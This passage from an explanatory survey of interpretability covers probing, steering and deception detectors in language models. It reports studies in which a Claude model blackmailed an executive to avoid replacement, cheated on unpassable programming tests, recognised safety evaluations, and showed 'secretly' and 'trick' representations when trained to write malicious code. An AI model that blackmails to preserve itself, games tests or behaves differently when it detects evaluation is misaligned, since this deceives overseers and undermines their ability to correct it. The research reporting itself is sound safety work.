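This does not prove that the scoring models relied on these cues. In the few fuzzing items where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. The labels also contained real information. When Chen cut texts at random points, so that position was no longer a clue, one scoring model reached a correlation with activation of 0.331 for 49 features when given the correct labels, and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. But the higher correlation still accounts for only about 11%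 of the variation in activation. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best result a rule can achieve without the label.

Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two models while varying the source of the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the wording. For simulation scores in Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but for three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Part of this instability could arise because many features have labels of similar quality, so small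 changes reorder them, but a single score is still weak grounds for trusting a particular label.

Predicting when a unit is active also does not show how it affects the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The first test was whether each neuron responded to all texts that mention the concept in its label and to no others. The second was whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that their labels implied.

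### Testing a label against its rivals

New stimuli are most useful when competing labels predict different responses to them. The table lists five labels that could all describe units selected with stories like Anna's, and shows whether the units should respond to five new kinds of text under each label.

| Label | Anna misses the move | Anna watches the move | An inventory is out of date | Anna misremembers where she put the keys | Anna is out, but nothing moves |
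|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Any false information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outdated information | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| An object moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone is absent | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Adding more stories of the first kind would confirm all five labels equally. The other four columns distinguish the labels, because no two rows are the same. In practice the responses will be graded, and a unit may fit none of the rows. Writing down the predictions before recording prevents the researcher from adjusting a label to fit the results.

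The label should also predict what happens when the model goes wrong. Suppose a researcher believes that certain units represent where Anna thinks the keys are. On stories that the model answers incorrectly, the units should usually represent the wrong place before it answers. If they represent the right one, either the error arises later or the model does not use these units for this question. The researcher can also copy the units' activations from the version in which Anna watches the move into the version in which she misses it. The model should then answer "shelf" instead of "drawer" when asked where Anna will look. Its answers about where the keys really are and what Ben believes should stay the same.

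## Looking for honesty, deception and emotion in activations

Safety researchers want to look for dishonesty inside a model because the text it writes may not show how that text was produced. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe two cases from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When they added a direction associated with desperation to the model's activations, it cheated more often on programming tasks, but an example transcript contained no visible sign of desperation. They also had to use an earlier version of the model to study blackmail, because the final version recognised evaluations so readily that it never blackmailed anyone in their scenario.

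Building a detector also requires a definition of dishonesty. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes. A model that believes an error from its training data and repeats it is honest but not truthful. To detect a lie, a researcher therefore needs to compare what the model says with evidence of what it represents as true.

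### From paired instructions to a score for each token

Zou and colleagues likened their method to neuroimaging and called each reading a scan. They adopted the Hopfieldian view, so they looked for patterns across many units.

For honesty, they placed the same true statement after two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token of the statement and used the differences within pairs to find a direction. The simplest way to do this is to subtract one condition's average activations from the other's, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a mass-mean probe:

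$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{dishonest}} - \bar{x}_{\text{honest}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot x$$

Suppose a layer has two units, with these invented activations:

| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Dishonest | (5, 3), (6, 1), (7, 2) | (6, 2) |

The direction is (6, 2) − (2, 4) = (4, −2). The midpoint of the averages is (4, 3), which scores 4 × 4 − 2 × 3 = 10, so 10 can serve as the threshold. A new token with activations (5, 1) scores 18 and counts as dishonest, while one with (3, 4) scores 4 and counts as honest.

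Zou and colleagues usually used principal component analysis instead. They reversed the sign of every second difference, so that a shift common to all the pairs appeared as variation in two opposite directions. They then took the direction with the most variation. For their lie detector, they added up the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token.

The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. The group then tried it on situations without such instructions. In one, a student has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report their grade, which was a D−. The model first admitted to the D−. When the prompt added that the student had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the dishonesty score rose.

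### Intent, topic or instruction

Zou and colleagues found the direction using pairs in which the model read the same true statement under both instructions. The recordings contained no lies, and only the instruction differed systematically. The 90% accuracy therefore shows that the activations carry information about the instruction. The model might be preparing to deceive when told to be dishonest, or its attention blocks might just be copying information about the word "dishonest" to later tokens.

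The gradebook example shows that the score also responds to the topic of lying. In its honest answer, the model mentioned the temptation to "say that I did better" before rejecting it, and the detector flagged those words. Zou and colleagues concluded that the detector picks up activity associated with lying as well as lies themselves. Their immorality detector had a similar problem, responding to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They acknowledged that it may not reliably track intent, "if one exists".

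They also argued that language models knowingly give false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2-Chat gave the correct option the highest probability only 29.9% of the time. A truthfulness direction picked the correct option up to 69.8% of the time. This shows the activations contain information the answers do not reflect. To call the model dishonest, one would also have to show that it uses this information to judge what is true.

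A brain-imaging study of lying would have the same problem if the experimenter told volunteers when to lie. A volunteer who gives a false answer on request deceives nobody, and may also have to suppress the true answer and remember the instruction. A detector built from those scans might respond to the extra effort, so it could miss a practised liar and flag an honest person who found the question difficult. Its accuracy on instructed lies would not show whether it worked on people who lied for their own reasons.

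New test cases can separate these explanations for a language model:

| Case | Told to lie | Text about lying | False statement | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It hides a fault to make a sale, and denies it when asked | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It misleads a buyer using only true statements | No | No | No | Yes |
| It plays a character who thinks the Earth is flat | No | No | Yes | No |
| It repeats an error from its training data | No | No | Yes | No |
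| It explains why lying is wrong | No | Yes | No | No |
| It ignores an instruction to lie | Yes | No | No | No |

A deception detector should respond only to the first two cases. A detector of false statements would miss the second and respond to the third and fourth.

### Deception probes on new data

Deception probes have scored almost perfectly in some later tests. *Rift* (2026) collected honest answers and lies about 12 facts in each of three fields (geography, science and history) from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. It trained a linear probe on one field and tested it on the other two. The AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, was 1.000 for every combination. But *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template used to produce the lies. Switching from capital cities to chemical symbols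 does not rule this out if the template stays the same.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found a very different result in models of the same size. It tested probes on arguments that models had written for correct answers and for plausible but wrong ones. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy was 70 to 80% in models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% in versions trained to reason. The comparison shows that the perfect scores in the other study are weak evidence about deception in general, though it does not prove that they came from the template, because the two studies used different tasks.

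Boxo and colleagues also found that deception does not correspond to a single direction. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had found about 20 usable directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some may carry the same information. Others may reflect things that accompany wrong answers, such as a more cautious style or weaker evidence. The method does not distinguish these two kinds of direction.

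The choice of training data matters more than these high scores suggest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes on data in which models speak as characters who contradict the facts. One was trained on simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations. Another came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who used a contrast like that of Zou and colleagues to train a supervised deception detector. The study treats this mainly as a comparison of training datasets, because what a probe can confuse with deception depends on the dataset. It also notes that some "deception" probes had in effect learned to detect lies, which are only one form of deception.

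Writing style is another possible confound. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on standard tests became very unreliable when the data changed. Adding varied writing styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen, in models with 4 and 27 billion weights. This suggests that narrow training data largely caused the failures, and Kumar concludes that it also largely caused an apparent decline in probe performance in larger models. A probe that works on new styles may still fail on a new kind of deception.

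A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive answers when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Suppose the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of deceptive ones, and a probe with 0.96 catches about 56%. If deception is rare enough, most alarms will be false, as in the earlier example of false-belief units. A study should therefore report detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold chosen before the test.

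### Changing the activations to test a direction

A researcher can test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations, which is called steering. If $h$ is the residual stream at one token, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, then

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Zou and colleagues steered a model to name the world's highest mountain correctly after a prompt told it to lie, and incorrectly after an ordinary question. On TruthfulQA, adding the honesty direction raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2-Chat from 35.9% to 42.4%. Using a separate direction computed for each question raised it to 54.0%.

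Steering can show differences between directions that aren't visible in their accuracy. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues looked for directions that track how pleasant a situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard linear probe, predicted pleasantness best but had little or no effect on the model's text. The difference between averages did best overall across prediction, steering and the loss of accuracy after removing the direction. However, they judged the steered text with a program that detects positive and negative sentiment, so a change of tone could have counted as success.

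An effect on the output also does not prove that the model normally uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three internal units and returns its input unchanged:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, although the output would change if it were not. The third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants to copy in the value from an input of 5 along the direction

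$$v = \frac{(1,\ 1,\ 0)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The activations for an input of 5 are (5, 0, 5). The two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the researcher adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (2,\ 2,\ 0)$$

The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction $v$ appears to carry the input, but it consists only of a unit with no effect on the output and a unit that is normally inactive. The first unit differs between the inputs, and copying this difference along $v$ activates the second unit.

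Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, which tends to complete "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". They searched for directions that encode the order of the first two names, then copied activations from a sentence with the names reversed. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

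| What they replaced in layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing one direction inside it greatly weakened that answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the block's output. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 coordinates, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the output, which allows for many misleading directions. The researchers consider interventions on the residual stream less vulnerable to this problem, and further experiments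 supported the direction they found there.

Steering has a weakness similar to that of these experiments, which copied values between inputs. In the three-unit network, adding 1 to the second unit raises the output by 2, even though that unit carries no information about any input. Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but to establish that it normally does, a researcher also has to show that its activation varies with the behaviour without steering and that removing this variation changes the behaviour.

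### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues combined several of these tests in their study of emotion. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, such as happiness, calm or desperation. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave one direction per emotion, with the other emotions as the control. They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and removed the main directions of variation in those activations from every emotion direction.

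The directions responded to emotional situations in new texts, even when the text did not name an emotion. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller and asked for more. In the later layers, the direction for terror was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. Simple word recognition is an unlikely explanation, because only the dose changed.

The researchers then showed the model pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, asked it to choose between them, and ranked the activities by its choices. Activation of the "blissful" direction correlated with the ranking at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" direction at −0.74. Steering with these directions while the model read about an activity moved that activity up or down the ranking as expected. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the correlation between activation and preference,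 so directions that better predicted the model's choices also tended to change them more.

To study harmful behaviour, they had the model act as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The table shows how often the model used blackmail when they steered it at a strength of 5% of the typical size of the residual stream.

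| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Opposite changes had opposite effects, which a general disturbance of the model would not explain. Without steering, the desperation direction was also more active on versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, although there were only six versions. The results for other emotions were less consistent. Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, and strong steering towards anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

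On seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against desperation and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. Together with the natural activations, these results are good evidence that the directions influence behaviour. They do not show that desperation is the main cause of blackmail or cheating, and the researchers expect many other representations to contribute.

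The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, whichever character it belongs to. To look for a lasting emotional state in the assistant, the researchers trained a probe that did well on held-out dialogues, including ones in which a character hid an emotion. But the ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training data, and did not claim to have found a lasting state.

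They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles how a person acts when feeling an emotion and that depends on these representations. They say this does not imply subjective experience, and that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in the brain. The Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us about emotions in biological brains.

### Words that a model is ready to say

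In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that does not require a researcher to choose an emotion or another concept in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate how a small change in the residual stream at each layer would affect what the model says now or later. They average this effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

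$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens because a table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.

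Averaging over prompts is essential. Suppose that raising one unit slightly raises the score for "trick" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not associate the unit with that word. If the effect is 2 in both prompts, the lens associates the unit with "trick" even in a prompt where the model never outputs the word.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test. Ablating those representations sometimes caused harmful behaviour that had been absent.

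The researchers connect these findings with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They report that the representations found with the lens have several properties the theory predicts: the model can describe them, control them on request, and use them for different kinds of reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

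They tested this account further by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Ablating the representations that the training had introduced removed most of the improvement, which is stronger evidence of their role than a list of suggestive words.

The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A word such as "trick" in the readings is not enough by itself to show that the model is lying, because the model might be planning a deception, reading about one or suspecting one.

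Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, action and report. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They also do not claim that the model reproduces the whole structure of the brain's proposed workspace, because a transformer has no obvious equivalent of separate input processors and the information sharing they observed happens in a single pass through the layers.

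Anthropic invited outside responses to the paper. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache as two of the scientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions.

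### An audit of 17 models

Most reports of brain-like structure in language models concern one model or a narrow range of sizes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested four such findings in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. They did not test honesty or emotion, but they examined the same probing and steering methods.

They used four kinds of control. They selected units, directions and settings on one set of data and tested them on another. They measured steering strength relative to the size of each model's activations. They required a direction for Paris to favour Paris-related words over Tokyo-related ones, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither. Finally, they compared results with those from shuffled labels or invented concepts and reported the uncertainty.

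The second control matters because a steering vector of length 10 is half the size of an activation vector of length 20 but only a tenth of one of length 100. Wu and colleagues therefore used

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where $c$ is the chosen fraction. Without this adjustment, the same setting changed the activations by between 12% and 27% of their size in different Qwen3 models. Sofroniew and colleagues also expressed their steering strengths as a fraction of typical activation size, which avoids this problem.

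Steering seemed to become more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion weights when the test used raw units, a fixed layer and a score based only on the first token. Wu and colleagues then used some of 24 concepts to choose the layer and steering strength, and the rest to test those choices. Steering worked in every model, but they found no significant trend with size. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73).

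They call the original trend an artefact and report that correcting any one of the three choices removes it. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. When they used the stricter score but kept the raw units and fixed layer, the interval for the trend was −0.02 to 0.62, which only just includes zero. With all the corrections and fewer test prompts, it was −2.87 to 4.05, too wide to rule out a large trend in either direction. Their main result shows that steering does not require a large model, but it does not rule out an effect of size.

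The strength of the added direction also matters within a single model. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, adding the Paris direction at 20% of the activation size turned an ordinary story into a fluent one set in Paris. At 35%, the model repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". Researchers who test only one strength could therefore miss a real effect or mistake general damage for a weak effect.

| Reported finding | What the controls changed | What remained |
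|---|---|---|
| Concept steering emerges in larger models | No significant trend with corrected settings | Steering worked in all 17 models |
| Number neurons respond steadily more or less as numbers grow | A different selection rule also found neurons that prefer numbers in the middle | Strong responses to number in all 17 models |
| Separate neurons serve Chinese and English | The result depended on how the researchers ranked neurons | Some language-specific structure in most models |
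| Activations contain a map of the world | Nothing substantial | Readable coordinates in all 17 models |

The number result shows how the rule for selecting neurons can create a finding. Wu and colleagues presented the numbers 1 to 40 and first ranked neurons by their linear correlation with number. A neuron that responds most to 20 and less to 1 or 40 has a correlation near zero, so this ranking excludes it. When they allowed for a curved response, up to 43% of a model's top 30 neurons responded most to a number in the middle. Such neurons were common in the LLaMA models and rare in Qwen.

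For the language test, they first ranked neurons by each neuron's estimated effect on the model's predictions. Ablating neurons for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating neurons for English harmed English more in only five. When they ranked neurons by activation instead, ablating each language's neurons harmed that language more in seven of nine models. By these counts, the difference between the languages disappears, though they describe the result as a reversal. They used only 12 test sentences per language.

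The world map was the most consistent result. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of cities it had not seen, explaining between 43% and 68% of the variation in each. Shuffling the labels reduced this almost to zero, but this control does not show how much of the map was already in the embeddings, where Méloux and colleagues had found much of a similar map. Wu and colleagues also did not intervene on the map, so their result does not show that any of the 17 models uses it to answer questions about geography.
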